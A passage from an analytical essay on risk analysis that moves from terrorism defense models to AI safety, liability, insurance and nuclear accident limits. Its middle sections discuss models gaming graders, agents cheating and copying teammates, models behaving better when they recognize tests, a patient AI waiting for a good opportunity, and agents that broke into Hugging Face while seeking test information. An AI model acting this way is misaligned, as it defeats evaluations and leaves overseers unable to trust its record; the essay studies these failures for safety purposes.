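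Barry Ezell, a defender of the usual method, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of facts that only the terrorists have. They had illustrated the danger in the earlier paper with invented records of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
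|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defenses against type A. But type B works better for both groups. Its record is poor because ordinary attackers made nearly all of the type B attempts. If the new defenses push everyone toward type B, each group will succeed almost twice as often as it did with type A. An AI model's safety record can mislead in the same way if skilled attackers have so far concentrated on one kind of misuse and left another to amateurs.

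### Attackers who switch targets

Unlike a tornado, a terrorist can respond to better protection by choosing another target. Mueller (2010), in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, calls this the displacement effect. In Israel, some suicide bombers who found shopping malls well guarded blew themselves up on the street instead. American officials listed about 200 important bridges to protect, but a terrorist who gives up on those can choose another bridge or one of the country's 590,000 highway overpasses.

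In the basic test, r is the share of the risk that a measure removes, and it falls when attackers switch targets. Suppose guards reduce the chance of a successful attack on a station from 50% to 5%. If no attackers switch, the guards remove 90% of the risk. If half of them go to an unguarded station, where the chance is still 50%, the average chance of success is 27.5%, and the guards remove only 45% of the risk. If all of them go there, the guards remove none of the risk, even though the guarded station has no successful attacks.

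Mueller therefore wants officials to compare every protective measure with doing nothing and using the money to repair the damage and compensate victims after an attack. He makes exceptions where a whole class of targets can be protected and an attack would do great harm, as with nuclear plants and perhaps major ports. In the case of ordinary crime, American bus companies protected a whole class of targets cheaply by requiring exact fares and locking the money in a box, and robbers lost interest in buses altogether.

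Mueller thinks most terrorists don't search very hard for weaknesses. One man planned to bomb a mall in Rockford, Illinois, because it was nearby, and traded two used stereo speakers to an FBI informant for fake grenades and a fake gun. For attackers like him, the frequency of past attacks is a reasonable guide to future risk. Mueller's advice to leave most targets unguarded assumes that attackers have limited ability and that people can repair the damage. For nuclear weapons, he advises spending the money on stopping terrorists from getting one instead, because guarding particular places is futile when the attacker can choose where to set off the bomb.

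### Modeling the attacker's choice

Defenders can still use cost-benefit analysis. Cox proposes that the defender first work out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then pick the defense that leads to the best result for the defender. The National Research Council also urged the department to consider such models instead of assigning fixed probabilities to an intelligent opponent's decisions.

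*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) develops such a model. A defender divides money between two sites. The attacker sees the division and strikes the site where the value of a successful attack, multiplied by its chance of success, is higher. The defender doesn't know exactly how much the attacker values each site, so they have to work with probabilities. As in the ordinary test, the defender aims to minimize the expected loss plus the cost of protection.

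Protecting one site can raise the expected loss by diverting the attacker to a more valuable one. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 million at a warehouse and $100 million at a hospital, and the attacker only wants to succeed. If an attack would succeed 30% of the time at the warehouse and 20% at the hospital, the attacker chooses the warehouse, and the expected loss is $3 million. Better locks that cut the warehouse figure to 10% would send the attacker to the hospital and raise the expected loss to $20 million, so the locks would be a bad investment even if they were free. Bier concludes that a site can be "too secure", and that the best plan often leaves less valuable sites undefended.

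*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best defenses against chance and against a strategic opponent. A defender facing chance should concentrate money where it prevents the most damage, while one facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the damage at whichever site is most exposed. This agrees with the result in Brown and Cox's ports example, where spreading protection became the better choice once the terrorists could do research.

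Bier finds that spreading money across sites can reduce the chance of a successful attack at a reasonable cost only if the number of valuable sites is limited. Otherwise it makes more sense to pay for something that protects every site at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, includes border security and intelligence work in his model for this reason. When these measures succeed, the attacker has no unprotected site to switch to.

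The models need information that a defender may not have. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker decide where to strike and how much effort to make. More protection can discourage the attacker by making an attack less likely to succeed, or it can lead the attacker to try harder. Zhuang and Bier don't expect anyone to use their model for specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate. All these models also assume that the defender can list the sites an attacker might strike, but the fortress designer's list of the walls, the locks and the program's answers left out the timing, which the attacker used.

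### Optimization as an adversary

Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI can defeat its designers' plans much as an attacker would, even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Developers have to state what they want in a form a computer can score, such as a reward signal. The score will usually match their wishes in situations they anticipated, but some outcomes they would hate may score higher than any they considered. A weak system never finds those outcomes, but a strong one will pursue them because it is searching for the highest score.

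*AI safety mindset* gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who once suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. But the AI could score far higher by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. The essay suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to search for flaws in his own idea.

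This kind of failure doesn't require a machine that plans or intends to deceive. Suppose an automatic grader mistakenly gives a perfect score to one bad answer in 1,000, and no good answer ever gets a perfect score. A student who hands in one random answer has a 0.1% chance of benefiting from the mistake. If a program generates 5,000 random answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 99.3%, because any bad answer with a perfect score will outrank all the good ones.

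AI developers face this problem when they use a helper model to train a main model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the helper is more likely to be exploited when it directly provides the signal that the main model learns to maximize. The danger is smaller if the helper checks for something that training doesn't reward or punish. A grader's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model that has trained for weeks to maximize its scores.

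Yudkowsky expects this pressure to be strong in any AI capable of threatening humanity. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) argues that it would be strong because the practical ways of building such an AI rely on strong optimization, and because the AI would probably go on to optimize itself. The essay on the AI safety mindset concludes that developers should fix even very exotic flaws. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets line up, NASA should correct it even though the planets won't line up during the mission, because the crash shows that the design is faulty.

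The essay accepts that this might be a waste of money for a word processor that nobody uses for critical work. Its advice is therefore compatible with cost-benefit analysis, provided the probability of a failure includes the chance that something will search for it.

### When worst-case assumptions make sense

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates several reasons for assuming the worst, which he thinks people often confuse. Yudkowsky's argument can make it seem that AI researchers should always do so.

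The reason closest to Yudkowsky's is that the threat is optimizing against you. If a hostile AI proposes a plan and ten clever people look for a hidden trap in it, the AI will probably think of one they miss. Only a tiny fraction of possible plans are disastrous, but that doesn't protect you, because the AI isn't choosing at random.

A different reason is that most of the AIs that training could produce may be bad. Some researchers expect training to produce an AI with the wrong goals because there are more ways to get the goals wrong than right. But training isn't aimed at producing a bad AI. If half of the possible AIs were safe, Shlegeris says, people would have a 50% chance of survival. The risk depends on how common dangerous AIs are, so ordinary probabilities apply.

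The risk of catastrophe can therefore be written as

P(training produces a hostile AI) × P(a hostile AI finds a way to do great harm)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI is hostile, and the world's defenses have ten gaps. If a hostile AI has a 90% chance of finding each gap independently, it is practically certain to find at least one. Closing nine of the gaps lowers its chance of finding one only to 90%, and the total risk from 5% to 4.5%. Better training that makes a hostile AI half as likely would lower the risk to 2.5%, even with all ten gaps open. But if the AI is much weaker and has only a 10% chance of finding each gap, closing nine of them reduces the risk by 85%. The value of partial defenses therefore depends on how good the AI is at searching, as well as on how many gaps remain.

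Shlegeris's other reasons concern what to work on, not how likely disaster is. Cryptographers assume that a spy reads every message because a method that survives this will also work in easier conditions. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still study unusually dangerous scenarios, because extra work changes the outcome most in scenarios where the odds are about even. On the curve that Shlegeris uses, a little progress does about 25 times as much good when the chance of disaster is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Preventing 100 unlikely accidents can also be worthwhile because one of them may well happen, and so can allowing for people's tendency to plan too optimistically.

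Schneier's objection to worst-case thinking applies to anyone who uses these other reasons as evidence that catastrophe is likely. The objection is weaker when a capable opponent is searching for weaknesses, because the opponent makes bad outcomes more probable. Even then, the worst case isn't certain, because there may be no such opponent.

### Are AI models adversaries?

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher and a critic of Yudkowsky, argues that computer security is the wrong model for training AI because the mathematical laws that govern training don't study a defense and adapt to it as a hacker does. Pope agrees that people would need a security mindset if they had already created a misaligned AI. But he thinks it is more useful to ask how to avoid creating one, and that developers have made enormous progress on this, mostly because large models trained on human text tend to extend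 limited instructions in sensible ways.

*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a forum discussion, adds that machine learning tolerates changes such as doubling a model's size, while comparable changes would ruin a rocket. It also argues that hardly anyone had demonstrated the failures Yudkowsky's side predicted, except in toy systems. That second argument is out of date, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working models.

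*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies to the claim that training isn't an opponent by arguing that intent doesn't matter. If a database has an easily discovered flaw, some users will get into files they shouldn't see, whether or not they meant to attack it. On this view, any system that learns will tend to find flaws in the rules around it. The grader example supports this for flaws in a score. It doesn't show that the resulting model would have harmful goals, so Pope could still be right that training rarely produces an enemy. But a model can do the same damage without harmful goals. The agents in the Hugging Face case were only seeking information about a test, and that made no difference to the people defending against them.

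Time and risk also hold human attackers back. Good computer security can't stop a major government from reading someone's files, but it can force the government to send a burglar instead of working over the internet. Most criminals give up well before resorting to burglary, because it takes time and can end in prison. This is why imperfect locks are worth buying, and why Bier can assume that an attacker gets only one attack.

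An AI system may have much less to lose from each attempt than a human attacker. Its operators can run many copies, so it doesn't have to choose one target, and a failed attempt may use only a little computing time. But it still needs that computing time, and developers can give it more to lose by detecting failed attempts and shutting it down. The comparison with human attackers is therefore a reason to prefer measures that make it hard to keep trying over measures that only make each attempt unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the total risk is 63% over a million attempts, but only 1 in 100,000 if the system is stopped after ten failures.

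*AI safety mindset* is more pessimistic, and doubts that any security could hold an AI far more capable than people. It mainly advises developers to avoid facing such an opponent by building an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, and to treat other safeguards as a backup. Like the border security in Powell's model, this approach would leave an attacker no unprotected target to switch to. Pope recommends the same priority, and differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how likely developers are to succeed.

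### Cheating and test recognition

A model's failure rate can also depend on the other models around it. Suppose AI agents cheat 2% of the time when they work alone, but 40% of the time when a teammate has cheated.

A developer who tested such agents one at a time would measure a cheating rate of 2% and expect about two of every 100 to cheat. If half the agents had a cheating teammate, about 21 would cheat. Assuming that agents cheat independently can produce an even larger error. Two independent agents that each cheat 2% of the time would both cheat on the same job once in 2,500 jobs. If the second cheats 40% of the time when the first does, both would cheat once in 125 jobs.

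Agents that copied one another in this way wouldn't have to be adversaries, because copying a teammate's trick is different from searching for a way to harm people. But once one agent had found a weakness, others could use it without searching for it themselves, and the failure rate from before the discovery would no longer apply.

Test recognition is a more direct problem for measurement. Unlike a flood, a model might behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

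Suppose a model recognizes a share q of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it fails in a share m of all its tests, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is

m / (1 − q)

If the measured rate is 0.1%, the actual rate is 0.125% when the model recognizes 20% of its tests and 0.25% when it recognizes 60%. The actual rates of two models with the same score could therefore differ by a factor of two. As q, the share of tests the model recognizes, approaches 100%, the score gives almost no information about how the model behaves in use, however many tests the developer runs.

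The formula describes a bad case. A model may also recognize a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Signs of recognition are a reason to distrust a low failure rate, but they aren't evidence that the model is hiding something. Developers can learn more by comparing the model's failure rates in tests it seems to recognize, in tests it doesn't, and in real use. If the rates are similar, recognition probably isn't distorting the results much.

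Even then, the comparison mostly covers failures that happen often enough to be counted. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who strikes only when success is likely. Suppose the chance of success on any given day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. A defender who watched for the first five days would probably have seen no attack. An AI that behaved this way could show no failures in tests or ordinary use, and that record would not show how it would act when a good opportunity came.

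## Losses that no one can insure or pay for

A government weighing an AI safety measure can count the harm to everyone, but a company has little financial reason to count harm to other people unless the law makes it pay. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the founders of security economics, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as bad technology does. He compared how banks handled cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money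 better.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but hardly any would spend $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon. In *The Threat*, Anderson reduces the problem to two people, Alice, who guards the system, and Bob, who bears the loss when it fails.

### A company can lose only what it has

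Making the responsible party pay for a loss, as American law did with the banks, works only if that party has enough money. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss and is legally liable for all of it. If the loss happens, the owners lose their $500 billion and the victims never receive the other $9.5 trillion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can collect more from it than it has.

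| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of halving the probability | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Value of limiting the damage to $1 trillion | $90 billion | Nothing |

A safety program that halves the probability and costs $10 billion a year easily passes the cost-benefit test, but the developer would lose $7.5 billion a year by paying for it. The incentive is even weaker in the last row, where a developer worth only $5 billion would treat the same catastrophe as a $5 billion loss. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company that would already be bankrupt has no financial reason to care how much more harm it causes. Companies with the fewest assets therefore have the weakest financial reason to be careful.

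An extinction would kill the developer's executives too, which gives them a personal reason for caution, but a small one compared with the stakes for everyone else. Even an executive who valued their own life at $1 billion would count a 1% risk of death as a $10 million loss, and might expect to gain far more than that if the company succeeds.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance could help by making developers pay each year for the risk of a distant catastrophe. An insurer with enough capital would base the premium on the danger a developer creates, and lower it if the developer became safer. Whether anyone will sell such a policy depends partly on whether losses occur independently of one another.

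If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and their losses are independent, the yearly total is as predictable as it was for data breaches. The insurer needs only a small reserve and can charge each firm about $10,200, slightly more than its expected loss of $10,000.

Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model and all fail together, once in 100 years on average. Each firm's expected loss is still $10,000 a year. But the insurer has to be able to pay $10 billion at once, and the investors who put up that money want a return on it every year. If they require 8%, the premium rises to about $83,000, and few firms would buy a policy that costs more than eight times their expected loss. The risk has become practically uninsurable, although everyone knows exactly how likely and how large the loss is.

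In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurance company Swiss Re, listed nine criteria for an insurable risk:

| Criterion | What insurers look for |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay for the worst case |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate |
| Frequency | Losses are common enough to measure |
| Information | The customer doesn't know far more about the risk than the insurer |
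| Premiums | The price covers the claims, and customers can afford it |
| Coverage limits | The policy pays enough to be useful without endangering the insurer |
| Public policy | The coverage fits society's values |
| Law | The law allows the coverage and is reasonably clear |

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI and found that the worst problems were maximum possible loss, average loss and information. Insurers can't see how a customer uses AI, which makes it hard to guard against two information problems. Customers may become careless once they are insured (moral hazard), and those with the most dangerous systems may be the keenest to buy insurance (adverse selection).

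*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this assessment inconsistently. In one passage, generative AI fails three criteria and strains five, while in another it fails three and strains six. The second passage also lists loss frequency among the failures in place of average loss, which contradicts the Geneva Association's expectation that losses will become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. The first count, which leaves one criterion satisfied, is therefore more believable.

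The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate. The ratings cover business losses such as copyright claims and bad medical advice, which are far easier to insure than an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the likely cost of a copyright claim from many earlier ones.

### Insurers are pulling back

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers have filed for such exclusions. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so.

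Specialist insurers sell AI coverage, but they limit it to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in coverage. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, from its own money, to settle a single copyright case. According to Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, insurers won't offer more because they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses", as could happen when 10,000 firms all use the same model.

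Developers pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for copyright and similar claims. A business that paid $100,000 in that period and then lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $100,000. Much like the British bank customers in Anderson's example, the business would bear most of the loss even though OpenAI can do more to fix the model.

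Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses. But even if coverage grew a hundredfold from OpenAI's reported $300 million, the resulting $30 billion would pay for only about 0.3% of a $10 trillion loss.

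### Copying nuclear liability

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover it at a price that power companies could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the act's three layers of coverage. Insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the act caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it.

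The country has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so an accident at one would cost the operators an average of about $130 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a reason to watch the others. The industry's safety institute inspects plants and shares good practice. It once got a power company's top executives removed by showing the company's board and the federal regulator the warnings those executives had ignored.

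Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI. The developers of the most advanced models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, so they would pay even if they had been careful. It would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the developer's customers or suppliers. The law would cap this liability and require developers to buy insurance.

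The insurance requirement is meant to correct for overconfidence. The developer that races ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, but it would have to pay a premium based on the danger regardless of what it believed. Trout also expects insurers to pool their money, as they do for nuclear plants. A pool with no competitors has good reason to pay for safety research and inspections, because no rival can benefit from them for free.

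He argues that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But society should want them to do less if the expected harm exceeds the benefits, as Weil says in defense of strong liability. Trout wants the cap to be well above what the liable company could pay. A $200 billion cap would instead reduce the most that the $500 billion developer could lose by 60%. It is also unclear who would sell $200 billion of insurance, since the layer of coverage nuclear insurers provide is only $500 million after almost seventy years.

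Another difficulty, according to CSIS, is that reactors are few and in known places, and one agency supervises them all, whereas thousands of businesses may use the same AI model. The shared layer would also be harder to fund. If five AI developers split $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion just after a catastrophe that had probably reduced the value of every AI company.

### Punishing near misses

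Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts can't collect damages after the worst of these, so Weil would have them charge developers earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers and manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for releasing a system that might have deceived people on a much larger scale.

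According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 billion. If the release also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that ends in court, punitive damages of $10 billion would make the developer's expected payment $1 billion as well. Halving both chances would then reduce the developer's expected payment by $500 million, even if no catastrophe ever happened.

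The example works because there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, the damages for each near miss would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the $500 billion developer is worth. An extinction would be valued at $80 quadrillion if we count only people alive today, so damages of $10 billion would be enough only if there were 8 million near misses. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the method fails for catastrophes that come without warning. If such catastrophes seem likely, he would consider requiring government approval for AI models, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

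The threat of damages could also lead developers to prevent the small harms that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, a company might train its model never to manipulate volunteers in drug trials, but leave it no more honest in other situations. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger and said that damages should depend heavily on whether the steps that prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk.

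Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that such a use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, so a developer might find it less risky to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the problems a court would face. The intruding agents did little damage that anyone could claim compensation for. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI but asked it for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. Under Weil's rule, a court would also have to decide how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about such risks.

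### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk from hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

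The proposal assumes investors would lose an average of 2% of the fund each year. Because the risk is new and hard to judge, they would want four to six times that amount on top of it, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the fund a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold between $350 million and $500 million. AI Frontiers suggests the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

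Developers would pay more for the bonds if an independent safety index rated them poorly. The increase could matter a great deal to a small company, but even a doubled bill of $20 million is trivial for one worth $500 billion. The threat of losing access to the bonds would be more persuasive if the law required developers to have them.

Defining the disaster that triggers a bond's payout is also difficult. A bond that paid only after a court decision could leave victims waiting for years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI gaining unauthorized control of more than a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not cover the disaster that happens. Unlike a hurricane, an AI catastrophe would probably also cause technology shares to crash, so investors would lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time.

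AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also have stayed away because they disliked the trigger or already owned too many technology shares. The price also couldn't show how likely extinction is. Investors would lose everything in an extinction whether or not they owned the bonds, so they have no reason to ask for extra interest to cover that risk.

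### The government as insurer

Compared with a $10 trillion loss, all these sums are small:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million | 0.003% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds | Up to $500 million | 0.005% |
| Nuclear insurers and operators together | $13.5 billion | 0.14% |
| Trout's suggested cap | $200 billion | 2% |
| Entire value of the developer | $500 billion | 5% |

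Only governments could pay for much of the rest. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993, after IRA bombings in London had driven insurers out of the market, and the United States did something similar after September 11. In these schemes, taxpayers cover losses above what private companies can bear, which keeps insurance available so that businesses can still borrow and build.

A public guarantee can also make developers less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses "charity hazard", the carelessness that comes from expecting a rescue. Charity hazard requires a disaster large enough to force the government to step in, and an industry so important that the government would prop it up. A leading AI developer could meet both conditions. If the guarantee were free, taxpayers would pay for failures that the developer was responsible for preventing.

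CSIS therefore wants developers and insurers to pay for losses first, with a federal guarantee covering only losses above their share. It wants Congress to prepare the guarantee now but introduce it in stages, because nobody can set the right terms without data on AI losses.

Trout would make developers pay the government for the guarantee in advance, through a fee for each large training run based on the run's risk. If experts thought a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be $10 billion, and a developer that halved the risk would save $5 billion. The nuclear program also charged plants a fee, but based it on their power output, so a plant didn't pay less if it became safer.

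The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would want to give low estimates, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The method can encourage experts to answer honestly, but their estimates may still be wrong.

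The fees would help fund safety research, with the largest subsidies going to projects that several developers support. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four companies would have $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single company would get no subsidy. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, which each company would otherwise prefer its rivals to fund.

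Trout notes that governments could not cover the losses from an existential catastrophe either. A fee equal to the expected loss can still influence developers, because they pay it before anything goes wrong. If extinction is counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, a developer would pay $80 billion for a 1 in a million chance of causing it. For a 1 in 10,000 chance, the fee would be $8 trillion, which no company could pay, so it would amount to a ban.

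### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would make developers safer even where they could cover the losses. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together, hoping that insurers would improve computer security as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. The cyber insurance market grew but did little to strengthen security.

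Many victims never reported attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so cyber insurers could not reliably predict future claims from past ones. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many customers' premiums. Most insurers also had no reliable way to judge a customer's security. They sent long questionnaires, but a firm could truthfully answer that it used a second login check even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

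Insurers therefore based most premiums on a firm's revenue and industry. Suppose a firm could spend $30,000 on better security and reduce its expected losses by $50,000. Without insurance, it would gain $20,000. If it has full insurance and its premium depends only on revenue, the insurer gets the $50,000 benefit and the firm is $30,000 worse off.

Insurance can also make it harder to learn from failures. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because victims might use that record in court. This reduces what the insurer pays without making the next attack less likely.

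They expect the same problems with AI and want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests before anything goes wrong. They praise a 2025 California law that makes large developers report risks and safeguards, although it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. By Anderson's reasoning, such a small penalty gives a developer hardly any reason to prevent the harm, so the law's effect depends on what regulators and the public do with the reports.

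In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that even crude premiums would slow a reckless industry. If premiums rise with the size of a company or how widely people use its models, developers pay for some of the risk they add as they expand. Some cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on questionnaires, and AI insurers could test a model by trying to make it misbehave. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but says he finished the research before joining it.

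His best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers were much closer. With a hundred reactors running, their estimate implied an incident about every four years, so experience could soon show whether it was roughly right. Experience could test estimates for moderate AI failures in the same way, but not for extinction.

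Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would have a financial reason to make sure the others were careful. A mutual would also avoid a problem with companies insuring themselves through subsidiaries, which is that a subsidiary depends too much on its parent to restrain it. But if all the leading developers want to move quickly, a mutual they own may not stop them.

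The two sides agree that insurance needs help from the law. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California policy group that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, since a company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. Schwarcz and Wolff would make incident reporting compulsory, and Trout also wants companies to share more data. The two sides disagree mainly about whether insurers would use this information to demand safer models. The record of cyber insurance suggests that governments shouldn't rely on insurers to do so.

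### Preventing a loss that nobody could pay for

A regulator can still apply cost-benefit analysis to an AI catastrophe that no insurer will cover. The 10,000 firms with the same AI model couldn't buy affordable insurance, even though their expected loss was exactly $10,000 each, because the insurer had to keep $10 billion available. A safety rule needs no such reserve. If a regulator could halve the chance of the shared failure by requiring tests that cost each firm $3,000 a year, the rule would prevent $5,000 of expected loss per firm, so its benefit would exceed its cost.

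Insurers may also refuse because they don't know how likely a loss is. An insurer can then leave the market, but a government still has to decide whether to require the tests. Without insurance, private prices won't make developers careful, which is a reason for public rules. How strict those rules should be is still a question for cost-benefit analysis.

Compensation after a $10 trillion disaster spreads the burden and helps survivors rebuild, even though it doesn't bring back what people have lost. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A reserve fund of any size would be worthless in that case, and only measures that make extinction less likely would have value. If a government charged developers a fee for the risk of extinction, it could therefore spend all the money on safety research and keep nothing for claims.

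## Probability limits for accidental nuclear detonation

A nuclear power company can share the cost of an accident with insurers and the rest of the industry, but no fund could make up for a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in an American city. The people responsible for nuclear weapons therefore had to decide beforehand how unlikely such an explosion must be. They set a probability limit, a fixed maximum probability of failure that a system must meet before anyone uses it. They did this instead of weighing costs against benefits for each weapon or demanding zero risk, which no usable weapon could meet.

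### Hurricanes and hydrogen bombs

In 1955 an Army office tried to work out how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. The study itself doesn't appear to be publicly available, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) describes its method. The Army's analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years, such as earthquakes, floods and tornadoes. For each one, they estimated the size of nuclear explosion that would have done as much harm. The nation had survived these disasters, they reasoned, so it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They allowed roughly the full disaster rate in wartime and a tenth of it in peacetime:

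| Size of explosion | Peacetime limit per year |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 1 in 3,300 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 |

The Hiroshima bomb belongs in the 10 to 100 kiloton row. Each limit covers all American weapons in its size range combined. Together, the limits allow about one accidental explosion every 17 years, usually of less than a kiloton. The 1957 report found the limit for weapons under a kiloton too loose, because it left only a 60% chance of ten years without an accident.

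An engineer needs a limit for a single weapon, which the 1957 report calculates as

a × T / n

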